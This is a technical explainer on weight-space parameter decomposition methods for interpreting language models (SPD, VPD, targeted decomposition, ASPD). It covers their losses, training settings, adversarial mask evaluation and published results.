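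Down matrices are different because their output enters the residual stream without passing through another layer of neurons. Some of it reaches the final token scores along a nearly linear path, so nothing filters out stray contributions. Separate outputs for many superposed circuits would add a lot of noise, and in theoretical constructions the best Down matrix is often a single linear map that serves all the circuits. The correct decomposition would then be one component made of hundreds of subcomponents that are nearly always on. A dense result for a Down matrix therefore doesn't prove that the decomposition failed, but it does make the individual subcomponents uninformative, since another set with the same sum would work equally well.

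### Gated layers

In a common kind of gated layer, each neuron applies the function $z\,s(z)$ to one of its two inputs before multiplying them, where $s$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. guydar, in *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, rewrites such a layer as

$$\sum_i s(a_i\cdot x)\,\big[(a_i\cdot x)(b_i\cdot x)\,p_i\big],$$

where neuron $i$ reads along $a_i$ and $b_i$ and writes along $p_i$. The factor $s$ acts like SPD's mask. With every mask at 1, what remains is a simpler layer that just multiplies pairs of numbers. The gated layer therefore already looks like a decomposition, though of a different network, and guydar notes that whether parts "sum to the weights" depends on how one writes the weights down. guydar proposes starting SPD from the layer's own neurons, or from several noisy copies of each, but hasn't tested this.

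The simpler approach is to split each of the three matrices separately. A subcomponent of one input matrix can be removed wherever the other input matrix produces values near zero at the same neurons. Subcomponents of the two input matrices also multiply each other at every neuron they share, so they can interact even when that neuron is strongly active.

### Decomposing only one behaviour

A full VPD run is wasteful if the question concerns only one kind of text. But running VPD on that text alone doesn't work well, because it leaves the read vectors unconstrained along directions that don't occur there. Deleting a part then has unpredictable effects on other text.

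Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, solve this by adding a catch-all part for each matrix, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents. Training alternates between the target text and ordinary text. On the target text, adversarial masks scale the catch-all part down, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all part stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of text but never to the catch-all part, so any mechanism that the target text doesn't use ends up in the catch-all part.

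In one test, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS, the language that styles web pages, in the same four-layer model that VPD had decomposed. They used about 7% of the full run's computation and found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full run, and reproduced the output at least as accurately. When they ran the model with only these subcomponents, it mostly predicted "the" on English text, and its KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried.

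They also applied the method to a 12-layer model, using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Deleting the subcomponents specific to each prompt erased both completions and barely changed the model's other predictions. In a harder test, they swapped the write vectors within one pair of subcomponents in an attention matrix and one pair in a Down matrix. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". This is good evidence that the parts are real, because the training doesn't optimise for swaps and these were the only two pairs they tried.

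A targeted decomposition finds different parts from a full one, however. In the four-layer model, the two import prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition, while a targeted run on the same prompts finds 77. Subcomponents that are always active together on the target can merge into one, and the method finds only the portion of a higher-rank mechanism that the target uses. It can also miss backup mechanisms, because when either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the output, the importance penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all part. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this for CSS.

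So targeted decomposition is a good way to find and edit a behaviour, but it can't show that it has found everything the model does with that text. It also doesn't help judge whether a whole layer is entangled, because most of the layer stays in the catch-all part.

### Tying parts to activation features

VPD trains its parts mainly on the model's final output, which gives a weak signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) introduces ASPD, which trains on the output of the matrix itself. ASPD pairs each rank-one part with one feature of a sparse autoencoder and switches the part on only when that feature is active. It learns the features and parts together by minimising the error in the matrix's output plus the error in rebuilding the activations. Unlike VPD, it does not require the parts to sum to the weights or unneeded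 parts to be removable in any combination.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix in each of three models. They tested interpretability by asking a language model to pick the odd one out of five passages, four on which the same part was active and one on which a different part was active. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small, Up matrix | Gemma-2-2B, Down matrix | Qwen-3-8B, attention output matrix |
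|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder treated as a weight decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

They also deleted the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. On Qwen-3-8B, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on the feature when they deleted ASPD parts as when they deleted random parts. Deleting VPD parts did no better than deleting random ones.

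VPD's score on GPT-2 small rises from 0.37 to 0.53 if a part counts as active only when its importance exceeds 0.1, so the lower score counts less against VPD than it seems to. The same change hardly helps on the two larger models, where VPD's scores stay close to chance. In Gemma, VPD's parts also responded to many of the same tokens, which suggests that training hadn't separated them. It isn't clear whether better settings would have fixed this, but VPD will probably be difficult to use on a model of this size.

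The comparison also gives some evidence that parts that behave like activation features become harder to label when they must add up to the model's weights. When Cao and colleagues added this sum requirement to the transcoder, the interpretability score fell from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Removing it from a version of VPD that also trained on the matrix's output made little difference. The unconstrained parts aren't necessarily better descriptions of the weights, since a transcoder can be easy to label and still compute its output differently from the original layer.

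Dropping the requirement that the parts sum to the real matrix also makes deletion ambiguous. In the example with $5I$ and three parts of strength 5, subtracting the first part from the real matrix leaves $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$, while the other two parts sum to $\begin{pmatrix}2.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix}$. Deleting the first part from the model would therefore have a different effect from deleting it from the decomposition. Cao and colleagues subtracted parts from the real matrix, so their editing results apply to the model, but those results don't show that the remaining parts describe what is left.

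### Matching the method to the purpose

| Purpose | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A quick baseline, or a first look at one task | SVD, with learned masks if there is task data | Perpendicular parts, no more than the rank |
| Studying parts of any rank that span several layers, in a toy network | APD | Memory use, and the choice of $k$ |
| Finding directions for fine-tuning | L3D | Parts that can't be deleted, and little testing on language models |
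| Decomposing a toy network with known mechanisms | SPD | Random masks can miss harmful combinations |
| Judging the structure of whole MLP layers in a small language model | VPD | Expensive training, and poor results so far on larger models |
| Finding, editing or removing one behaviour | Targeted decomposition | Merged parts and possibly missing backups |
| Labelling and editing parts of a matrix in a model with billions of weights | ASPD | Parts that needn't sum to the weights or survive arbitrary removals |

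## Running the decomposition

A VPD run freezes the model's weights and trains only the subcomponents and the network that predicts their causal importances. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one full run in enough detail to reproduce it, including most of the settings that can make a run fail.

### The model and its subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own four-layer model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The model processes up to 512 tokens at a time. VPD decomposes 24 of the model's matrices, which hold about 28 million of its 67 million parameters, but does not decompose the token tables.

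Each layer has six matrices, two in the MLP (Up and Down) and four in attention (query, key, value and output). The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. The user must decide in advance how many subcomponents each matrix gets.

| Matrix | Size | Subcomponents per layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Up | 768 × 3,072 | 3,072 |
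| MLP Down | 3,072 × 768 | 3,584 |
| Query and key | 768 × 768 each | 512 each |
| Value and attention output | 768 × 768 each | 1,024 each |

That makes 9,728 subcomponents per layer and 38,912 in all. Their vectors hold about 121 million numbers, over four times as many as the original matrices, so the decomposition simplifies the matrices only if training leaves most subcomponents unused and few of the rest needed on any one token.

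The subcomponents of a matrix $W$ rarely add up to it exactly, and the leftover part makes up the difference:

$$\Delta = W-\sum_c U_cV_c^\top .$$

The query and key matrices normally need $\Delta$, because 512 rank-one pieces sum to a matrix of rank at most 512, and a trained 768-by-768 matrix usually has a higher rank. But $\Delta$ can have any rank, so it could hide a whole mechanism. VPD guards against this by fixing $\Delta$'s causal importance at zero on every token, so the model has to work just as well without it.

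### From importances to masks

The importance network is a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. For each token, it takes in the inputs to all 24 matrices and returns 38,912 causal importances. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. It can also use later tokens, which the model can't. This makes sense because what the model computes at one token can affect its later predictions.

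If VPD used the importances directly as masks, an importance network this large could learn to output values that give the right prediction even if the subcomponents had nothing to do with the original computation. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training this way makes nearly perfect reproduction trivial. VPD therefore keeps SPD's mask formula, $m=g+(1-g)\,r$, in which the importance $g$ is only a lower limit on the mask and the importance network doesn't control $r$.

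Suppose three subcomponents of an Up matrix add 3, 2 and −1 to a neuron's pre-activation, for a total of 4, and have importances of 1, 0.25 and 0. If $r$ is 0.4 for all three, their masks are 1, 0.55 and 0.4, and the pre-activation becomes $3+1.1-0.4=3.7$. If $r$ can differ between subcomponents, the pre-activation can be anywhere from 2.5 to 5. If the model's output changes noticeably anywhere in that range, either an importance is too low or the weights are badly split, and training has to correct whichever is wrong.

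The importance network's raw scores can be any number, and VPD clamps them to the range from 0 to 1. A plain clamp would have no gradient below zero, so a subcomponent whose score fell below zero could never recover. SPD avoided this by letting importances go slightly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that negative masks made training unstable and caused most of the spurious splitting of subcomponents that SPD had shown under a high importance penalty. They call this a math bug in their LessWrong post about VPD. VPD keeps the importance at exactly zero, but passes through 1% of the gradient whenever this would raise the score. Anyone who adapts older SPD code should check this detail first.

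### Random and adversarial masks

One of the two ways VPD chooses $r$ is at random, drawing a fresh uniform number for every subcomponent on every token. For each token, it also randomly picks how many of the 24 matrices to mask and which ones, and leaves the others intact. SPD worked best with two separate losses, one that masked all the matrices together and one that masked them one at a time. The second loss takes more compute because it requires a separate pass through the model for each matrix. A random subset can contain all the matrices or only one, and masking it takes a single pass.

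For the adversarial masks, VPD adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to make the output as different from the original as it can. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this step, an adversary could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing, even though it could scale down only supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* points out that the adversarial search tests both the subcomponents and the importance network's choice among them.

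An adversary that could tailor its masks to each text would be too strict. In a layer with many superposed circuits, it could make the noise from the inactive ones add up instead of cancelling, so a decomposition that most people would consider correct would fail. VPD limits this by keeping one set of $r$ values and carrying it over from batch to batch. The set has one value for each subcomponent at each of the 512 positions in each of a batch's 64 sequences, about 1.3 billion values. The text in each position changes at every step, so values that exploit noise in one text soon stop working, while those that exploit a systematic flaw remain effective.

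Reusing the values also saves computation, because three small updates per training step are enough. But the adversary may get stuck on a poor choice of masks, which would make its loss misleadingly low. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with a new adversary that starts from scratch.

### The five losses

Let $N$ be the number of tokens in a batch, $M$ the number of weights being decomposed, and $D$ the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model $f(x;W)$ and those of the masked model $f(x;W'(r))$. Let $s_c=\sum_t g_{t,c}^{\,p}$ be the total importance of subcomponent $c$ over the batch, with each importance raised to a power $p$. The losses are then

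$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{random}}&=D\big(f(x;W),\,f(x;W'(r))\big)\quad\text{with } r \text{ random},\\
\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}&=\max_{r}\,D\big(f(x;W),\,f(x;W'(r))\big),\\
\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}&=\frac1N\sum_c s_c ,\\
\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}&=\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c),\\
\mathcal L_{\text{leftover}}&=\frac1M\sum_{\text{matrices}}\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

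| Loss | Purpose | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Keeps the output right under typical removals, and stops training from stalling early | 0.5 |
| Adversarial | Keeps the output right under the most harmful removals | 0.5 |
| Importance | Makes each token need as few subcomponents as possible | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Breaks up subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | Makes the subcomponents themselves add up to the weights | 10,000,000 |

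Training minimises the weighted sum of these losses, but the sum is a poor measure of progress. At the end of the published run it was 24.6, with about 24.0 from the leftover loss and about 0.6 from the other four terms combined. Those four determine whether the parts mean anything, yet a large improvement or collapse in any of them would barely show in the total, so plotting each loss separately is better.

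Before the main training, 400 warm-up steps fit the subcomponents to the weights using only the leftover loss. The main run takes 400,000 steps and processes about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. Each step takes a lot of compute because it runs the decomposed model forwards and backwards four times (three for the adversary and one for the random masks) and also trains the importance network.

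### Lowering the exponent

Bushnaq and colleagues want to minimise L0, the number of subcomponents with nonzero importance on a token. L0 has no useful gradient, so VPD uses $g^p$ instead and lowers $p$ steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 over the run.

At $p=2$, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so there is little pressure to remove it. Two subcomponents at 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5, compared with 1 for a single subcomponent at 1. Early training therefore favours spreading importance over several subcomponents, which makes the optimisation easier. At $p=0.4$, an importance of 0.1 adds 0.40, and two subcomponents at 0.5 have a total penalty of 1.52, so the penalty is lower when the importance is concentrated in one subcomponent and the other is at zero.

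For this reason L0 starts high and falls throughout training. A high L0 halfway through isn't a sign of failure, and the importance loss early in the run is a better predictor of the final L0. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend tuning the coefficient rather than the schedule.

### One subcomponent, two jobs

A piece restricted to rank one may still do more than one thing. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a subcomponent had two unrelated functions, one when its activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

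Consider a subcomponent that writes to four ReLU neurons, which receive no other input:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}V^\top
=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}V^\top
+\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}V^\top .$$

When $V\cdot x=5$, the first two neurons fire and the others are inactive. When $V\cdot x=-5$, only the last two fire. If the model uses the first pair for dates and the second pair for closing quotation marks, the single piece on the left covers both uses. The two pieces on the right separate these uses, and each token still needs only one piece, because the other only pushes inactive neurons further below zero.

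The importance loss is the same for these descriptions. If dates and quotation marks each occur on 100 tokens in a batch, the merged piece has an importance of 1 on 200 tokens, and the separate pieces each have an importance of 1 on 100 tokens. The total is 200 either way, so separating the merged piece would not lower the loss.

The frequency loss breaks this tie by penalizing each use of a piece more heavily when the model uses that piece often. The penalty is $200\log_2 201\approx1530$ for the merged piece and $2\times100\log_2 101\approx1332$ for the two separate pieces together. The published coefficients weight the frequency loss half as much as the importance loss, so the split lowers the combined penalty by about 10%.

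The problem can involve far more than two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical example with 64 circuits in layers of width 21, using a construction from the LessWrong post *Ping pong computation in superposition*. Eight neurons in each layer act as memory slots, and each circuit has its own pair of slots, $i$ and $j$. A number starts in slot $i$ and alternates between the two slots from layer to layer, with each circuit transforming it in its own way. There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, and only one circuit is active at a time. The remaining neurons encode the current pair, and these codes produce large negative biases that silence every slot except the destination.

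Between two layers, each circuit uses the one weight that connects its starting slot to its destination. The 64 weights form an 8-by-8 block, and each column holds the weights of the eight circuits that start from the same slot. A column has rank one, so eight pieces can cover all 64 circuits. When one of the eight circuits in a column is active, the model needs that column's piece, and the silenced slots block the piece's output for the other seven.

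Each token therefore needs one piece whether there are eight pieces or 64, so the importance loss does not favour separating the circuits. The eight-piece answer would score very well on sparsity and on reproducing the output, but each piece would combine eight unrelated circuits. If each circuit is active on 100 of 6,400 tokens, the combined penalty is about 5.8 per token for eight pieces and 4.3 for 64, so the frequency loss favours the correct answer, though training might not find it.

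Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the logarithm mainly by trial and error, but they also give an argument for it. Suppose one stores a subcomponent with $b$ bits of precision, so that its rounding error is about $2^{-b}$, and that each use does damage proportional to the $n$th power of this error. To keep the total damage over $f$ uses below a fixed limit, one needs

$$b\ \ge\ \frac1n\log_2 f+\text{constant}.$$

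A subcomponent that matters more often needs more bits per description, and describing it at each of its $f$ uses takes a total that grows like $f\log_2 f$. This assumes the damage per use is about the same for every subcomponent, which is a strong simplification. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that their formula is the best choice.

The penalty helps separate circuits only when they act on different tokens. If several circuits in a matrix all act on every token, separating them correctly doesn't lower the penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect VPD to have trouble telling them apart. If the circuits are very common but not always active, a correct split should lower the loss in theory, but they don't know whether training would find it.

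A simple way to check whether a subcomponent combines separate jobs is to sort its strongest examples by the sign of its activation and read the two groups separately. The choice of sign is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both $U$ and $V$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged. Even in the final decomposition, one subcomponent of an attention value matrix is labeled as having one sign for function words and the other for content words. This may be a single useful distinction or two separate jobs, and the label alone isn't enough to tell which.

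### Settings that go wrong

Bushnaq and colleagues found that the importance coefficient, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate usually need the most tuning for a new model. The other settings work over a wider range of values, but most of them produce recognisable signs of failure when set badly.

| Setting | Published value | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance coefficient | 0.0002 | Too many subcomponents are active at once | The decomposition collapses and reproduces the output poorly |
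| Frequency coefficient | 0.0001 | Fewer subcomponents, with several unrelated jobs each | Same signs as too high an importance coefficient |
| Leftover coefficient | 10,000,000 | The subcomponents at full strength fail to reproduce the output without $\Delta$ | Training suffers, but only at extreme values |
| Subcomponents per matrix | 3,072 (Up), 3,584 (Down) | No room for some of the mechanisms | Training works less well |
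| Strength of the adversary | 3 updates per step, learning rate 0.01 | A stronger adversary can still wreck the output | Valid decompositions fail, if it can tune masks to single texts |
| Final exponent $p$ | 0.4 | Harder optimisation | Many small importances remain |

The importance and frequency coefficients must be tuned together, because raising either one makes the decomposition sparser. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting with the frequency coefficient at half the importance coefficient. If individual subcomponents combine several functions, one can raise the frequency coefficient and lower the importance coefficient to compensate. They suggest starting the leftover coefficient low and multiplying it by 10 until the subcomponents reproduce the output almost perfectly with every mask at 1 and $\Delta$ removed.

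The right number of subcomponents is hard to know before a trial run. After the run, a plot of the logarithm of each subcomponent's average importance usually shows a sharp gap between alive and dead subcomponents. Counting the subcomponents that ever have nonzero importance is less reliable, because tiny, meaningless importances inflate the count. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training works best with up to about twice as many subcomponents as the model needs. Their own run had nearly four times as many as ended up alive, so they could probably have used fewer and saved compute.

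When Cao and colleagues applied VPD to larger models, the importance penalty was often too weak or too strong, so subcomponents were active far too often or hardly ever. Yet their main VPD runs used the same coefficient, 0.00001, on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Because VPD is so sensitive to this setting, its poor results on the larger models may be partly due to tuning.

In some variants, Cao and colleagues adjusted the coefficient automatically. After the first tenth of training, they raised it when L0 was more than about 15% above a target and lowered it when L0 was well below. This didn't change their overall conclusions about VPD, which makes tuning a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out problems with the learning rates. An automatic rule like this is convenient, but it makes L0 a number the user has chosen, like $k$ in APD, so L0 can no longer be used to judge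 how complicated a layer is.

Other schedules can also work, at least on easier problems. In their targeted decomposition of CSS, Vigouroux and Sharkey raised the importance coefficient from zero to 0.003 during the first 10% of training, then lowered it to 0.0003 by the end. They started the adversary after 20% of training. For the two import prompts, they stopped lowering $p$ at 1.0. On the four-layer model, they started the adversary after 80% of training.

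Vigouroux and Sharkey also had to handle dead subcomponents, whose vectors can still disturb the output when the masks leave them on. They added a loss computed with every mask at 1 and the leftover part removed, and they shrank the vectors of any subcomponent that had low importance throughout a batch. Either remedy is worth trying when a run has many dead subcomponents and the output is wrong even with every mask at 1.

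### What the published run found

Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were alive at the end, meaning that each had an average importance above one millionth. This threshold is low, since a subcomponent that is fully important on one token in 500,000 still passes it.

On an average token, 205 subcomponents had nonzero importance, or 2.1% of those alive. That is between eight and nine per matrix, whereas a matrix of rank 768 would need 768 if it used all its dimensions at once. The decomposition reproduces the model's output imperfectly, especially against a strong adversary, so a more exact description of what the model does on a token might need more than 205 subcomponents.

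### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism in an MLP layer will often need at least one subcomponent from the Up matrix and one from the Down matrix. VPD trains them separately, so Bushnaq and colleagues group them afterwards by looking for the shortest description of which parts the model uses. They count a group as active on a token if any of its members has an importance above 0.01, and give each grouping the cost

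$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is now the number of tokens on which group $i$ is active, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to pick one group from the list. The term $\alpha r_i$ stands for the effort of inspecting everything in the group.

Two subcomponents that are always active together should be merged, because the description then names one group where it previously named two, and the amount to inspect stays the same. If they are active together only some of the time, merging them means inspecting a part that isn't needed on the other tokens. For two equally common subcomponents, where a fraction $q$ of the uses of each coincide with a use of the other, merging lowers the cost if

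$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups, an $\alpha$ of about 6.6 merges subcomponents that are active together at least half of the time, and an $\alpha$ of about 60 merges only those that are active together at least 90% of the time. Setting $\alpha$ too low merges separate mechanisms that merely occur in similar text, while setting it too high leaves real components in pieces.

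The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It picks each merge at random, mostly from the five or so that give the lowest objective, because always taking the lowest can lead to a poor grouping that it can't undo later. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective.

The method is limited to subcomponents active on the same token. This is a serious gap in attention layers, where a query part at one token interacts with a key part at another. It matters less within an MLP layer, since Up and Down always act on the same token.

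Grouping after training also makes the adversarial test stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents form one mechanism, the test should scale them down together, but during training the adversary can remove one and keep the other. VPD may therefore mark more subcomponents as important than a method that learned the groups during training would. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice. They also didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully.

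## Checking that the parts reproduce the model

The first check after a run is to keep only the important parts on each token, delete the rest, and compare the predictions with the original model's. A large difference means the decomposition has missed something or marked the wrong parts as important. Agreement proves very little, because a decomposition that has nothing to do with the model's workings can still match its predictions perfectly.

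### How a lookup table passes

Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a lookup table with one invented part per input. A small version shows how it passes the check. The matrix $2I$ doubles every vector in the plane. Suppose the data are 1,000 vectors of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle. For each input $x$, we invent the part $2xx^\top$, which turns $x$ into $2x$ as it should, and mark it as important only on $x$. These parts sum to $1000I$, so we add one last part, $-998I$, to bring the total to $2I$, and mark it as unimportant everywhere.

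The part invented for $x$ always stays on when the input is $x$. The output then depends on what we do with all the others:

| The 999 other invented parts | The last part | Output on $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | $2x$ |
| On | On | $2x$ |
| On | Off | $1000x$ |
| Off | On | $-996x$ |
| Random strengths | Random strength | Anywhere from about $-497x$ to $501x$ |

The lookup table gives the right output when only the important part is on and when all parts are on. It also looks very sparse, at one part per input. But it fails when only some of the unimportant parts are on, so it breaks VPD's rule that any combination of unimportant parts must be removable.

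The stricter rule also changes which parts count as important. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both could count as unimportant under a looser rule. Under the stricter rule both are important, because removing only one shifts the output by 3.

Training can produce parts that act like entries in a lookup table, matching the model's output on particular inputs without reproducing its computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a tiny network that computes the absolute value of each input number with two ReLU neurons. On random data, the transcoder recovered those neurons almost exactly. Olah then replaced 5% of the data with one repeated input, whose first three numbers were 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this input and produced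 its output, although the network doesn't treat the input specially. Using this one feature instead of three made the transcoder sparser. Olah found that such features appear when the combination of repetition and sparsity pressure is high enough. Olah describes the work as preliminary, but ordinary text contains many repeated passages, so the problem probably isn't confined to toy models.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

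The any-combination rule also makes it possible to build general explanations out of particular ones. Let $S_1$ be the set of parts that are important on text $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set for text $x_2$. To explain both texts with one smaller set of weights, we keep every part that is in either set. On $x_1$, this keeps everything in $S_1$ and also turns on some parts that are unimportant there. The rule says that turning them on must not change the output, so

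$$f\Big(x_1;\sum_{c\in S_1}P_c\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1;\sum_{c\in S_1\cup S_2}P_c\Big),$$

where $P_c$ is part $c$ and $f(x;W)$ is the output on $x$ with weights $W$. The same holds for $x_2$. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to go on like this from single texts to narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole model.

The lookup table's parts give the wrong outputs when combined. If we keep the parts for 100 evenly spaced inputs, they sum to $100I$, which multiplies each of those inputs by 100 instead of 2.

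### The published scores

Bushnaq and colleagues report how well their decomposition predicts text from a validation set under different masks. They use cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. They also report the pretraining compute recovered, which is how far through its original training the model was when it had the same cross-entropy. All rows for the decomposition exclude the leftover part $\Delta$.

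| What stays on | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent, scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
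| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth, which seems tolerable for a description that uses 205 subcomponents per token. But the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so the description may be missing much of what the model learned in the rest.

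Small differences in cross-entropy correspond to large differences in training compute because a model improves very slowly late in training. The first 0.01 alone corresponds to 18% of the compute. The percentages probably make the decomposition look better than it is. The model's learning rate fell throughout training, which tends to lower the loss towards the end, so a shorter run with its own schedule would probably have reached 2.94 on less than 11.8% of the compute.

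Bushnaq and colleagues found only one other method with a published figure of this kind, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD decomposes all the layers and recovers 8 to 27%. They caution that comparing these figures assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently, and the models are so different in size that I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

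The table also shows that the "unimportant" subcomponents matter collectively. The cross-entropy rises fairly steadily as they are turned down, from 2.72 with all of them at full strength, to 2.84 at half strength on average, to 2.99 when every mask is at its lower limit, which equals the subcomponent's importance. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that importance is a matter of degree, although the outputs of their importance network are mostly all-or-nothing. They suggest training the network to predict a range of cut-offs, so that one decomposition could supply both short, rough descriptions and longer, more accurate ones.

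An average over all text can also hide a complete failure on a rare behaviour. Anyone explaining how a model closes brackets, for example, should compute the same scores on only the tokens where it closes them.

Matching the output doesn't guarantee that the activations inside the model match. In the published run, the mean squared error in the hidden activations was 0.41 with random masks and 0.85 with the importances as masks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained on this error directly in a separate run, and the error with random masks fell only to 0.33. They don't want it to reach zero, because the activations contain some noise from superposition that doesn't affect the output.

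### Scores that training can inflate

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that two of these scores are informative only because VPD doesn't optimise them: the score with importances as masks, and the score with every subcomponent of nonzero importance fully on. A method that trains on them can score almost perfectly without finding real parts, much as the lookup table does.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), an earlier application of SPD, trains with the importances as masks. It adds this loss to the random-mask losses because that loss is less noisy and helps training converge. This may be a sensible choice, but it makes a good score on that test much weaker evidence than the same score from VPD. The SVD method of Ahmad and colleagues also uses its learned numbers directly as masks, so its accuracy figures test only one combination of removals per task.

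The score with every part on is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Any split whose parts add up to the weights will pass. The score is still worth checking, because a bad one means some of the computation is in $\Delta$.

Random masks are harder to cheat, but they almost never remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once, which is the situation a short explanation describes. On a typical token, nearly 10,000 alive subcomponents are unimportant. If each gets an independent random strength between 0 and 1, their average strength is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51.

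This probably explains the result of a control run that Bushnaq and colleagues trained with the same settings but no adversarial loss. They compared the two decompositions at different values of $r$, which sets how strongly unimportant subcomponents stay on. Adversarial training improved the cross-entropy most at small $r$, where those subcomponents are nearly off, so the adversary seems to help with ordinary deletion as well as with contrived attacks. In their LessWrong post, they add that the adversary also seemed important for finding the right parts in individual circuits, and that this casts doubt on circuits from methods without an adversary.

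### What happens under attack

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the divergence under a new adversary the most important score. The adversary starts from scratch on 128 sequences of 512 tokens and adjusts the $r$ values step by step to make the KL divergence from the original model's predictions as large as possible. Each subcomponent's $r$ is the same across the batch.

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence |
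|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text is damaged but not complete nonsense. After 160, the model predicts much worse than if it gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability, which would produce a divergence of at most $\ln 50277\approx10.8$. A divergence of 25 requires confidently wrong predictions, and the adversary reaches it without changing any subcomponent that has an importance of 1.

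For scale, Goodfire reports a divergence of about 67.2 when all the decomposed matrices are set to zero. This isn't an upper limit. It is probably so high because only the current token's embedding then reaches the output. The model uses the same embedding table for input and output, so it would tend to predict that the current token repeats.

A claim that a decomposition is "adversarially robust" therefore means little without the number of steps the adversary took. Someone who stopped at 20 steps would see a moderate problem and could not tell from that result what happens at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using more steps for deeper models, and lowering the adversary's learning rate as the number of steps rises so that the product of the two stays near 2. It is best to report results at several step counts, as they do.

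The adversary used in training can't replace this test, because its loss gives too good an impression of how well the parts reproduce the model. At the end of the published run its loss was 0.57, while a new adversary reached 0.93 in the final evaluation. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the training adversary masks only a random subset of the matrices at each step and has separate values for each position in the batch.

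These attacks cover the whole model, so the figures don't show which layer the errors come from. Restricting the adversary to the subcomponents of a single Up or Down matrix, with the other matrices intact, would give a score for that matrix. I'd want these scores for every layer before drawing conclusions about the structure of any one MLP layer.

### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues respond to the attack figures by arguing that even a good decomposition would fail against an unlimited adversary, because the adversary could keep the noise of inactive superposed circuits from cancelling.

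An adversary's effect grows with the number of circuits. Suppose $n$ inactive circuits each shift some output score by $\varepsilon$, up or down at random. With all of them on, the total shift is typically about $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$. An adversary that turns on only the circuits that raise the score can shift it by about $n\varepsilon/2$. For 10,000 circuits, the adversary's shift is about 5,000$\varepsilon$, compared with 100$\varepsilon$ when all the circuits are on. To be robust to this adversary, a decomposition would have to mark nearly every circuit as important on every token, which would defeat its purpose.

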